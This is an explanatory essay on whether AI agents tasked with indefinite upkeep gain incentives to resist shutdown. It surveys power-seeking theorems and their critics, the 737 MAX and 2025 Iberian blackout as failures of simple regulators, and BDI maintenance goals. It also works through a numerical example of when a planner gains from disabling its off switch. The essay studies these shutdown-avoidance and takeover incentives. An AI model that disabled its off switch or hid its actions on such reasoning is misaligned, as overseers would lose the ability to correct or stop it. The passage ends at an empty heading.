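| An AI agent is safe if its only job is upkeep | Unsupported |

An endless task isn't enough to make a system dangerous, however agency is defined. Denying that a thermostat has a goal usually narrows the first claim, because most definitions of agency that exclude thermostats cover only systems that search or plan. Under those definitions, the claim is no longer about upkeep in general. A hospital that wants to know whether a controller is safe has to find out how it chooses its actions.

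### Whether anyone feared thermostats

An obvious and nearly correct reply is that nobody ever thought thermostats were dangerous. In "The Road to Wanting", even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, point out that a thermostat doesn't predict consequences or search through actions.

Soares also qualified his argument in an earlier talk, published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he led at the time. His example is the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the scores of possible actions and picks one that does well. Even if the broom is 99.9 percent sure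 that the cauldron is full, it keeps fetching water in case there is a leak. Soares argues that such a system would have an incentive to subvert attempts to shut it down, but he limits this claim to systems "sufficiently good at modeling their environment" and smart enough to recognise that shutdown would lower their score.

The float valve in a toilet cistern has much the same job as the broom. It opens when the water level drops and closes when the water reaches the mark. It doesn't add extra water to be on the safe side, because it doesn't estimate the probability that the cistern is full. Soares suggests that one way to make AI safer is to find systems that achieve goals without optimising an objective function in the traditional sense. Float valves and thermostats already do this for very easy goals, but when Soares gave the talk in 2017, nobody knew how to do it for hard ones.

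Even a capable planner might pursue its goal only within ordinary limits. A night porter whose job is to keep the vaccines cold will phone an engineer if the refrigerator fails. If the only remedy left were to take over the power company, he would conclude that the job had become impossible. An AI agent told to "keep the vaccines cold" could interpret the instruction as having similar limits or as an order to use any means available, since the wording is consistent with both.

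The loose claim has appeared in print, though, in Omohundro's one-sentence version of the argument, and the thermostat refutes that version.

### Why optimal agents tend to keep their options open

The claim about planners has some mathematical support. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states. In each state an agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

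A number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its value. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take many reward functions, work out how much reward an optimal agent could collect from s under each one, and average the results. They leave out the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

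POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for s, and V*(s) is the most that the agent can collect from s onwards.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that is permanently off stays in one state, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. A machine that can move at once to any of n states and stay there will choose the best of them. The best of n random numbers averages n/(n + 1), so this machine has a power of 2/3 with two states and 0.9 with nine.

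The main theorems concern what an optimal agent does. Suppose a machine can either shut down or stay on and settle in any of three working states, and it maximises its long-run average reward, so only the state in which it settles matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on.

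In Turner and colleagues' proof, whenever an arrangement of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a working state makes staying on the best choice. Arrangements that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour staying on. In Pac-Man, "game over" is a dead end, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions, the best policy is therefore to avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's own scoring.

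These results require an optimal policy, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the policies AI systems learn in complicated environments are rarely optimal. The results also assume a finite world whose state the agent can always see, in which shutdown is a dead end and there are enough alternatives elsewhere. The general result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. If γ = 0, an agent choosing between two paths picks whichever next state has the higher reward, regardless of how many options lie further along each path.

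Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Why a two-position rule falls outside the theorems

A thermostat's rule is a policy in this sense, because it gives a switch position for every combination of temperature and previous switch position. It is optimal for some reward functions. For example, if every state had the same reward, every policy would be optimal.

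But the theorems are about which policy is best for a given reward function. If someone swapped the rewards for 20 °C and 30 °C, an agent that had been keeping the room at 20 °C because of the reward would now heat it to 30 °C. The thermostat would keep the room at 20 °C, because its rule doesn't use rewards. The owner can turn the dial, but no setting makes the thermostat choose between staying on and shutting down. We therefore can't predict what the thermostat will do by counting reward functions.

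A thermostat also has very little power to gain by switching the heater on or off. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always get from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two states differ in power by at most 1 − γ. A room at 19.9 °C and the same room at 20 °C come close to meeting this condition. With γ = 0.999, the difference would be at most 0.001. After ten minutes on, the heater can go off for ten minutes, and nearly all the same temperatures remain within reach. The theorems predict that agents will avoid shutdown because it is irreversible, but a thermostat's two actions neither cause nor prevent shutdown.

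### From keeping options open to catastrophe

The theorems hold for optimal planners, but they may not predict much about real AI systems. Thorstad argues that they don't support predictions of catastrophe, which rely on a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. According to this claim, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. An agent could avoid shutdown without going that far. Power as Turner and colleagues define it would also help an agent whose goal was to save the whales. Thorstad adds, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

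Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. In the earlier example, the machine could settle in shutdown or in one of three working states. If a hundred harmless states replaced shutdown, the highest of the 103 random rewards would fall in Dreamland about 97 percent of the time, so most reward functions would favour going there.

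If the theorems predict behaviour, designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then the number of states on each side doesn't predict its choice, and shutdown being a single state doesn't show that the agent will avoid it. This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, because the count depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the world.

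Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from rearranged rewards. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Training doesn't select rewards at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

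These objections weaken predictions about agents with unknown goals more than they weaken the worry about upkeep, where the goal is known. If an agent cares only about keeping the vaccines cold, and predicts that they will warm up without it, it would judge shutdown to be bad. This follows from that one goal, regardless of how many other goals or states of the world are possible. Thorstad's point that agents can have several values still applies, though. If the agent also cared about the hospital's staff or the law, it might refuse to lock out an administrator even to save the vaccines.

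Thorstad also has some weak direct evidence about a real system. He asked GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research. An answer in a conversation reveals little about what a system would do with tools, a long task and nobody watching.

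Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that agents tend to seek power, finding "an element of truth" in it. His framework covers any goal that ranks final outcomes, so it doesn't require rewards that add up over time. But he proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. Suppose an agent can have either a large sum of money or a master key to the hospital. Each makes some outcomes possible that the other doesn't, so nobody can say which option gives more power, or which the agent will choose, without knowing more about its goal. An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal, but the controller of a vaccine refrigerator is unlikely to get such a chance.

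Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. One argument for this is that agents that didn't do so would sometimes make a series of choices certain to leave them worse off, so training would remove the habit. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. Thorstad says the assumption may not be obvious, and cites *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) by the philosopher Adam Bales.

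Even if AI systems gained power, humans might not lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what would have to be true for AI empowerment to lead to human disempowerment. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment and argues that many of these outcomes could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, an AI agent that took over the hospital's purchasing budget would have seized power it wasn't given, but the hospital could recover.

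### Weakness and lack of motive

Weakness is not the only reason a thermostat is safe. Suppose a hospital ran a thermostat's rule on a computer with an administrator's password and full access to the network. The program would have the means to do a great deal of damage, but it would still only read one temperature and set one switch, and it would never use the password. If the hospital connected the same rule to a much larger furnace, a fault could do much more harm, but the program still wouldn't guard its power supply.

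A capable planner that controlled only an ordinary heating switch would be in the opposite position to the thermostat on the hospital's computer, which has the means to prevent a shutdown but no motive. The planner might predict that a shutdown would let the room get cold, and so have a reason to prevent one, but it could do very little about it. It might still find unexpected uses for the switch. If it understood its owner well, it could make the house uncomfortable until the owner did something it wanted.

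A planner may behave well because it is weak. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice is more complicated. A weak planner might leave its off switch alone because an attempt to disable it would probably fail, but the attempt might become worthwhile if the planner later gained more access. A thermostat would follow the same rule even with more access. Two controllers with equally good records can therefore call for different amounts of caution when someone proposes to give them more access.

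The objection is partly right, because predicting and comparing the effects of actions is an ability a thermostat lacks. But a system such as language translation software can be highly capable in other ways without using its abilities to protect itself.

### Whether useful AI can do without planning

A more serious objection is that the thermostat may be irrelevant to the AI people want, because useful AI will need abilities that thermostats lack. Ashby's law of requisite variety implies that a regulator facing more kinds of disturbance may need more responses. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that planning also greatly improves performance. A driver who has learnt the street map, for example, can work out new routes instead of only following a memorised series of turns.

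Its other example is a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, checks inside, and comes back out for the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, and she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions.

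If Anyone Builds It holds that even a little planning gave animals an advantage, long before any reached human intelligence. Engineers may similarly find that a regulator becomes more useful with each bit of prediction they add. The thermostat shows that a regulator with no prediction is safe, but it doesn't show how much prediction an engineer can add before the argument about dangerous agents begins to apply.

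Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replies that broad ability doesn't have to come from a single agent with broad goals. He proposes that many AI services, each focused on particular tasks, could together do everything people expect from a general AI, including developing new services. He uses machine translation as an example of a narrow task that needs wide knowledge. A good translator has to know something about sport, chemistry and history, but a translation system only turns text in one language into text in another. More knowledge of the world improves its translations without widening its task.

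Upkeep could work this way too. In the hospital, one service could predict when a compressor will fail, another could draft an order for parts, and a third could suggest where to move the vaccines, with staff approving each step. Every task would end, and no service would have a goal that depended on its own survival next year. The vaccines could still stay cold for decades, because people and simple timers would keep starting new tasks. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, a 2025 newsletter essay, Drexler argues that every intelligence people had known came from biological evolution, and that this is why they expect intelligent systems to pursue their own goals and preserve themselves.

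The main counter-argument is economic. Tarsney expects people to choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. A hospital whose staff must approve every step will respond more slowly at night than one whose AI agent can act immediately. A competitor that removes the approvals may save money for years before anything goes wrong.

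Drexler argues that competition provides little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. This is plausible for decisions that take months anyway, such as whether to build a new hospital wing, because human review adds little delay. It is less convincing for upkeep, where decisions can be frequent and urgent. Still, many urgent decisions don't need a planner, because a fixed rule can handle them without waiting for human review, as when a generator starts in a power cut. The pressure to use an autonomous planner is strongest in unforeseen emergencies.

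Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thinks people will probably build general-purpose agents "unless actively prevented", because so many want to, and that advanced AI services would make them easier to build.

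## How simple regulators cause harm without being agents

Replacing a planner with fixed rules removes one source of danger but leaves others. Simple regulators played a central part in two air crashes that killed 346 people, in 2018 and 2019, and in a blackout that hit more than 50 million people in 2025. These regulators made no plans, sought no power, and did not choose actions in order to stop people from correcting them.

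### Four ways a feedback loop fails

A regulator responds to a false reading the same way as a true one. Suppose a vaccine refrigerator's thermostat is set to 5 °C, and its sensor drifts until it reads 8 °C too high. The thermostat then holds the vaccines at −3 °C, which ruins many kinds, while the display shows a steady 5 °C. More precise control would not fix this, because it would only keep the vaccines closer to −3 °C.

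A loop can also fail because its readings are correct but late. Take the proportional controller described earlier, with a gain of K, and suppose each reading reaches it τ hours late. If x is the room's distance from the temperature at which it would settle, then

dx/dt = −x/10 − 3K·x(t − τ).

The last term is the controller's correction, which depends on the temperature τ hours ago. If the delay is too long, the heater is still adding heat after the room has become too warm, and each swing is larger than the one before. The swings die away only if the delay is shorter than about π/(6K) hours. This limit is about an hour at a gain of 0.5 but only six minutes at a gain of 5, so a higher gain brings the room closer to 20 °C but makes the controller much less tolerant of delay. If the readings were ten minutes late, the heater's limited power would keep the swings in this room to a few tenths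 of a degree, but a more powerful actuator could do serious damage.

Integral windup can keep doing harm after its cause has gone. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and an open window doubles the room's heat loss. Even at full power the heater can hold the room at only 15 °C, which is 5 °C below the 20 °C target, so the integral controller's running total grows by 5 degree-hours every hour. Someone shuts the window when the total has reached 50 degree-hours. By then the controller's calculated output is 12.5 times the heater's maximum. The room returns to 20 °C after about four hours, but the total falls only while the room is above 20 °C. The heater therefore stays at full power for another ten hours, and the room reaches about 26 °C. Designers usually prevent this by freezing the total while the output is at its limit.

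Finally, several regulators can each work correctly and still cause a failure together. Suppose three cables share a building's load of 90 kilowatts, and each has a circuit breaker that opens above 40 kilowatts. If one cable fails, the other two carry 45 kilowatts each, so both their breakers open to protect the cables and the building loses power.

Tests on single devices can miss this kind of failure. Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through electronic units called inverters. Bialek (2026) writes in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that engineers understand individual inverters well, but not what happens when thousands work in parallel on one grid. In 2021, voltage oscillations appeared and disappeared for no apparent reason in northern Scotland, where wind farms dominate the supply.

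### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model and mounted them higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activates only when the pilots are flying manually with the flaps up.

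Normally the angle of attack falls again after the manoeuvre, and MCAS returns the stabiliser to its earlier position. In both accidents, though, a single faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle whatever the aeroplane did. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2020), describes what the original software did in that situation:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27° a second, by up to 2.5° at low speeds, which takes about nine seconds.
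2. The pilot used electric switches on the control wheel to move the stabiliser back.
3. When the pilot released the switches, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, because the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements could add up. If a pilot reversed only 2° of each 2.5° movement, the stabiliser would be 3° out of position after six commands. Once it was far enough out of position, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

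Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aeroplane's left sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 21° too high. In an early account of the flight data, Fortune (2018) reported that the trim system, which adjusts the stabiliser, moved more than 30 times as the pilots countered MCAS, and that the aeroplane stayed in stable flight until a final dive of about 30 seconds. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a false reading from the left sensor activated MCAS four times on that flight. The Lion Air flight lasted about twelve minutes and the Ethiopian Airlines flight about six, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020).

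Pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew experienced the same fault in the same aeroplane, used these switches and landed safely. Their fault report didn't mention the switches, and neither the flight manual nor pilot training covered MCAS. The next crew never identified the problem. Airline Ratings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the malfunction led to interactions "which the flight crew did not understand or know how to resolve". Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. An alert that the two sensors disagreed could have helped, but Boeing had mistakenly made it work only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

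Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was far out of position and they couldn't wind it back by hand. After they restored electric power to the stabiliser, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, attributed the collapse to a combination of several weaknesses in voltage control, with no single root cause.

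Operators control the voltage on a grid largely through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as coils without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Power lines produce more than they absorb when they carry little current, so a drop in the flow of electricity can also raise the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so every region needs its own way to control voltage.

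The trouble began at 12:03, when the voltage and frequency in Spain and Portugal started to swing 0.63 times a second. Investigators traced this to the controls of a renewable power plant, which Bialek says the reports do not name. A slower oscillation, in which Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe, followed at 12:19. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting ten power lines, cutting exports to France and disconnecting some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. All three measures also raised the voltage.

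Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's findings, gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
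| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, and its loss also reduced the flow on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, so protection devices disconnected other plants too. As with the three circuit breakers, the devices protected individual plants but made the problem worse for the rest of the system.

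Some of the devices also acted too early, as the first plants disconnected while the voltage on Spain's main transmission lines was still below its legal limit of 435 kilovolts. The panel found protection thresholds below the required level at some plants, and some devices had no delay to let a brief spike pass. The cause is unknown in other cases. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that plant owners had no fault recordings to provide.

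Spain's other means of controlling voltage were weak or slow. Solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. This was open-loop control, like running a heater on a timer, so a plant did less to hold the voltage down when its output fell. Several large conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time, and their owners faced no financial penalty. At 12:32 operators had about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity connected. They had to connect the rest manually and didn't have time to do it.

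Automatic load shedding then made the overvoltage worse. This system disconnects customers when the frequency falls, on the assumption that the grid is short of power. It worked as designed, but here it disconnected equipment that was absorbing reactive power. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects some commentators' claims that the blackout was due to the amount of renewable energy or a lack of inertia, the spinning mass in conventional generators that slows changes in frequency. It quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia wouldn't have kept the Iberian grid in step with Europe. Bialek thinks Spain added renewable plants faster than it adapted its control of the grid.

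### How this differs from dangerous agency

MCAS undid the pilots' corrections again and again, which must have made it seem like an opponent, but the software had no representation of the crew as a threat. Engineers had written a rule that reset it in the same way each time a pilot released the trim switches. When a crew used the cutout switches, MCAS had no way to switch the motor back on or look for another route to the stabiliser, both of which an agent protecting a goal might have tried.

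A simple regulator also doesn't respond to a repair by finding a way around it. If engineers cap the movement of a stabiliser, the software won't start moving another control surface instead. The engineers may still have missed a different fault, and although that fault won't change in response to their search, looking for it can be a large job. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the changes to the 737 MAX.

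People can therefore stop a faulty regulator if they know what is wrong, have a working way to shut it off and have time to use it. Someone can throw out the refrigerator's faulty sensor days after noticing the error, although the vaccines may already have spoiled. The Lion Air crew lacked the knowledge, the Ethiopian crew ran out of time, and the Spanish operators had less than 80 seconds from the first losses of generation until their grid fell out of step with Europe's.

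A simple regulator is easier to correct because it can't plan ways to avoid correction, but this doesn't limit the damage it can do. The damage depends on what the regulator controls and how fast it acts. A planner that took a week to gain access to a hospital's bank accounts would give staff far longer to react than MCAS gave the pilots, but it might use that week to hide what it was doing, which a regulator like MCAS can't do.

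### Standard safeguards

Engineers guard against false readings by adding sensors. A second sensor can reveal a fault, but the controller can't tell from the readings alone which sensor is wrong. The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time. When the readings are close, it uses the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result, which reduces the effect of an erratic sensor. Extra sensors help less if they share a weakness, since two sensors with the same calibration error will give the same wrong reading.

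Limits on a regulator's authority restrict the damage it can do, whatever the cause. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, by no more than 2.5° in total, and it can't reset until the angle has fallen. A second limit stops it before the stabiliser reaches a position that the pilots couldn't counter with the control column. If the system detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other. If that sensor then gives a false reading, MCAS can still make only one limited movement. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, such limits can reduce the range of disturbances a regulator can counter, but MCAS can still do its job because it needs only small movements.

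An independent trip is a separate device that shuts a regulator down when something goes wrong. A vaccine refrigerator could have a second thermostat, with its own sensor, that cuts power to the compressor at 2 °C and sounds an alarm. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added a monitor across the flight control computers that detects and stops faulty stabiliser commands, including those caused by a failed computer chip. How safe a trip is depends on the state it leaves the system in. Pilots can fly a 737 MAX without MCAS, but a grid can't keep running after losing a large share of its power plants, and in Spain the trips themselves drove the collapse.

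Manual override is the last safeguard, and both cases showed its limits. Boeing kept the cutout switches and added or revised eight emergency procedures. The FAA required new training, but it also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. On the grid, people could not have acted fast enough, so the expert panel recommended more feedback control, including automatic control of reactors and renewable plants that respond to voltage wherever possible. It also recommended protection settings that match the system's needs.

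## When upkeep gives a planner reason to resist shutdown

A thermostat heats a room only after it gets too cold. Correcting a problem after it occurs can't protect a system from permanent shutdown, because a system that is off can't respond. The system would have to act beforehand, which only some maintenance goals require.

### Restoring a condition and preventing its failure

Programmers of software agents call a maintenance goal reactive if the agent acts only after the condition has failed. They call it proactive if the agent also acts when it predicts a failure. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, allow for both kinds, building on Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*. ("BDI" stands for belief-desire-intention, a common design for agents that choose among stored plans according to their beliefs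 and goals.) They write a maintenance goal as maintain(*C*, *π*, *R*, *P*, *S*, *F*):

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for the hospital's vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | The condition to keep true | The vaccines are between 2 and 8 °C |
| *π* | A way of predicting whether *C* will fail | A forecast based on the compressor's condition |
| *R* | The recovery goal, an achievement goal for when *C* has failed | Bring the vaccines back below 8 °C |
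| *P* | The preventive goal, an achievement goal for when *π* predicts a failure | Move the vaccines to a spare refrigerator |
| *S* | The success condition, which ends the goal | The last dose has left the hospital |
| *F* | The failure condition, which also ends the goal | The vaccines have spoiled |

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014), in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, point out that the agent's designer supplies the prediction, *π*, separately from the goal. The agent could predict by extending a temperature trend by ten minutes or by simulating the hospital's budget for the next ten years. Its goal would be the same either way, but only with the budget simulation might it foresee that a budget cut will shut it down.

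Some programs contain no explicit *C*. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) discusses a robot with a rule that sends it to its charger when its battery runs low. The rule is meant to keep the battery above some level, but in many agent programs that purpose exists only in the designer's mind. A robot running such a program can't predict that the condition will fail, because it doesn't represent the condition.

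Prediction has practical benefits. In an example from Thangarajah and colleagues, a rescue robot has 30 minutes of battery life left and expects to need at least 15 minutes to reach its search area, so it recharges first. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, compared a reactive and a proactive Mars rover in a simulation where each had to visit places on a 20-by-20 grid. A full battery held 40 units, and each move used one. The reactive rover had to start considering a recharge once it was down to 20 units, a wide safety margin it needed because it could not predict problems. The proactive rover needed only enough charge to get back to its depot. Both reached all their destinations, but the proactive rover used less power.

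The rover in this experiment looked ahead by simulating many possible sequences of actions, so it was a planner with a maintenance goal. But it didn't keep adding precautions. Under Wu and colleagues' method, an agent waits when it has no other goals and no failed conditions. The rover's predictions concerned only its battery, and its only remedy was to recharge.

Acting early matters most when a failure does lasting damage. In *Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans*, White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017) simulated delivery trucks that could get stuck or damaged on flooded roads. Agents that changed their plans when they saw a threat achieved more of their goals than agents that replanned only after a failure, and their advantage grew as failures became more likely to cause lasting harm. Permanent shutdown is an extreme case of such harm, since it leaves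 a system unable to repair anything. The agents that planned ahead also reserved resources before other agents could take them, a small and harmless example of the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a planner would have reason to disable its off switch. A system earns 1 point for each step in which its condition holds. In each step there is a 1 percent chance that someone switches it off for good, after which the condition fails and the system earns nothing more. At the start, the system can give up 5 points to disable the switch.

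If the system disables the switch, it earns 1 point in each of the next H steps. Otherwise, it earns the point for step k only if it is still running, which has a probability of 0.99ᵏ. Before subtracting the cost, disabling the switch therefore gains

H − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴴ).

| Steps considered (H) | Expected points with the switch working | Gain from disabling it | Gain minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
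| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.99 |
| 10 | 9.47 | 0.53 | −4.47 |
| 33 | 27.94 | 5.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 62.76 | 37.24 | 32.24 |
| 1,000 | 99.00 | 901.00 | 896.00 |

Disabling the switch is worthwhile for the system once it plans at least 33 steps ahead. At first, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the gain, because a system shut down early also loses every later point.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyses a similar choice for a system that runs indefinitely but gives less weight to later rewards. If each step counts 99 percent as much as the one before and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per step, removing that risk is worth up to 48.75 points. If each step counts only half as much as the one before, removing the risk is never worthwhile, even when the risk is 50 percent per step.

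With a penalty of 5 points and a 1 percent risk, Saklakov's formula gives a threshold weight of about 96.4 percent per step. At that weight, a point 19 steps away counts for about half as much as a point now. A maintenance goal with no end therefore doesn't necessarily make a system give much weight to the distant future. A system that discounts the future steeply enough will leave the switch alone however long its job lasts.

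### Lookahead, threat model and action space

The incentive in this example depends on three features of the system, and removing any one of them stops the system from disabling the switch.

If the system looked only ten steps ahead, it would make a new plan at each step, calculate a gain of 0.53 points and decide that disabling the switch wasn't worth 5. It would make the same decision throughout a job that lasted years. The decision therefore depends on how far ahead the system plans, and the length of the job matters only if it affects this. In the extreme case, the system considers only the next step, like the agents that Richens and colleagues show don't need a world model.

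This protection works only because disabling the switch carries a penalty. Without one, a gain of 0.01 points would be enough for the planner to disable the switch, even if it looked only one step ahead. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that covers the case with no penalty. An agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about these actions only for their effects on what follows. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

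Short lookahead also makes a system less useful. A controller that plans ten steps ahead won't order a spare compressor that takes thirty steps to arrive. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a trade-off in which patience makes an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the shutdown button.

A second way to remove the incentive is to leave the switch out of the system's threat model. If the system assigns shutdown a probability of zero, it will calculate that disabling the switch gains nothing, however far ahead it plans. It could still plan years ahead for worn compressors and power cuts. Wu and colleagues' rover was this kind of planner, since the only threat in its model was an empty battery.

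Finally, the system might predict that losing the switch would gain it 37.2 points over 100 steps but have no action that affects the switch. Many BDI agents have limits of this kind. In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) study agents whose only strategies come from plans that a programmer wrote in advance. In their example, two players compete to bring a piece of gold to a depot. The rules allow either player to pick it up, but a player without a plan for doing so never will, and may lose as a result.

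Yadav and Sardina's logic lets a programmer check what an agent could achieve with a given set of plans. A hospital could in principle use this check to confirm that no combination of its agent's plans disables the off switch. The hospital would have to repeat the check whenever someone added a plan, because the agent would still prefer to stay on.

### One-off tasks and upkeep compared

A task with an end can create the same incentive. Suppose the system earns nothing for upkeep but gets 100 points for finishing a single job, which it can't do before step 100. With the switch working, it has a 36.6 percent chance of running that long, so its expected score is 36.6 points. Disabling the switch guarantees all 100, a gain of 63.4 points, compared with 37.2 for a hundred steps of upkeep. The gain is smaller for upkeep because a system that is shut down early keeps the points it has already earned,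 while an unfinished job earns nothing.

Jobs other than upkeep can therefore create this incentive, though quick ones create much less of it. If the same 100-point job were due at step 5, the planner would gain only 4.9 points by disabling the switch, slightly less than it would lose by doing so.

Unlike a job that can be finished, upkeep has no natural point at which a planner can stop looking ahead. If a job is worth 100 points, disabling the off switch can add at most 100 points, and once the job is done, the system has no further reason to stay on. With upkeep, the gain from disabling the switch keeps growing as the system looks further ahead. A system that always plans for the next hundred steps has as much reason to stay on after a hundred steps as it had at the start.

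A longer period also makes more kinds of threat relevant. An agent that has to deliver vaccines this afternoon can ignore next year's budget, the age of the building's wiring and the hospital's plan to replace its software, but one that has to keep vaccines cold indefinitely can't safely ignore any of them.

Sensible precautions against ordinary faults can also strengthen a planner's reason to disable its off switch. Suppose the refrigerator has its own 1 percent chance per step of breaking down beyond repair. Disabling the off switch then gains only 20.1 points over 100 steps, because a breakdown would often have ended the upkeep anyway. If the agent first arranges a permanent backup, the gain rises to 37.2. Over an unlimited period, the gain can't exceed about 49.7 points with the risk of breakdown, but has no upper limit without it.

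### What can outweigh the gain

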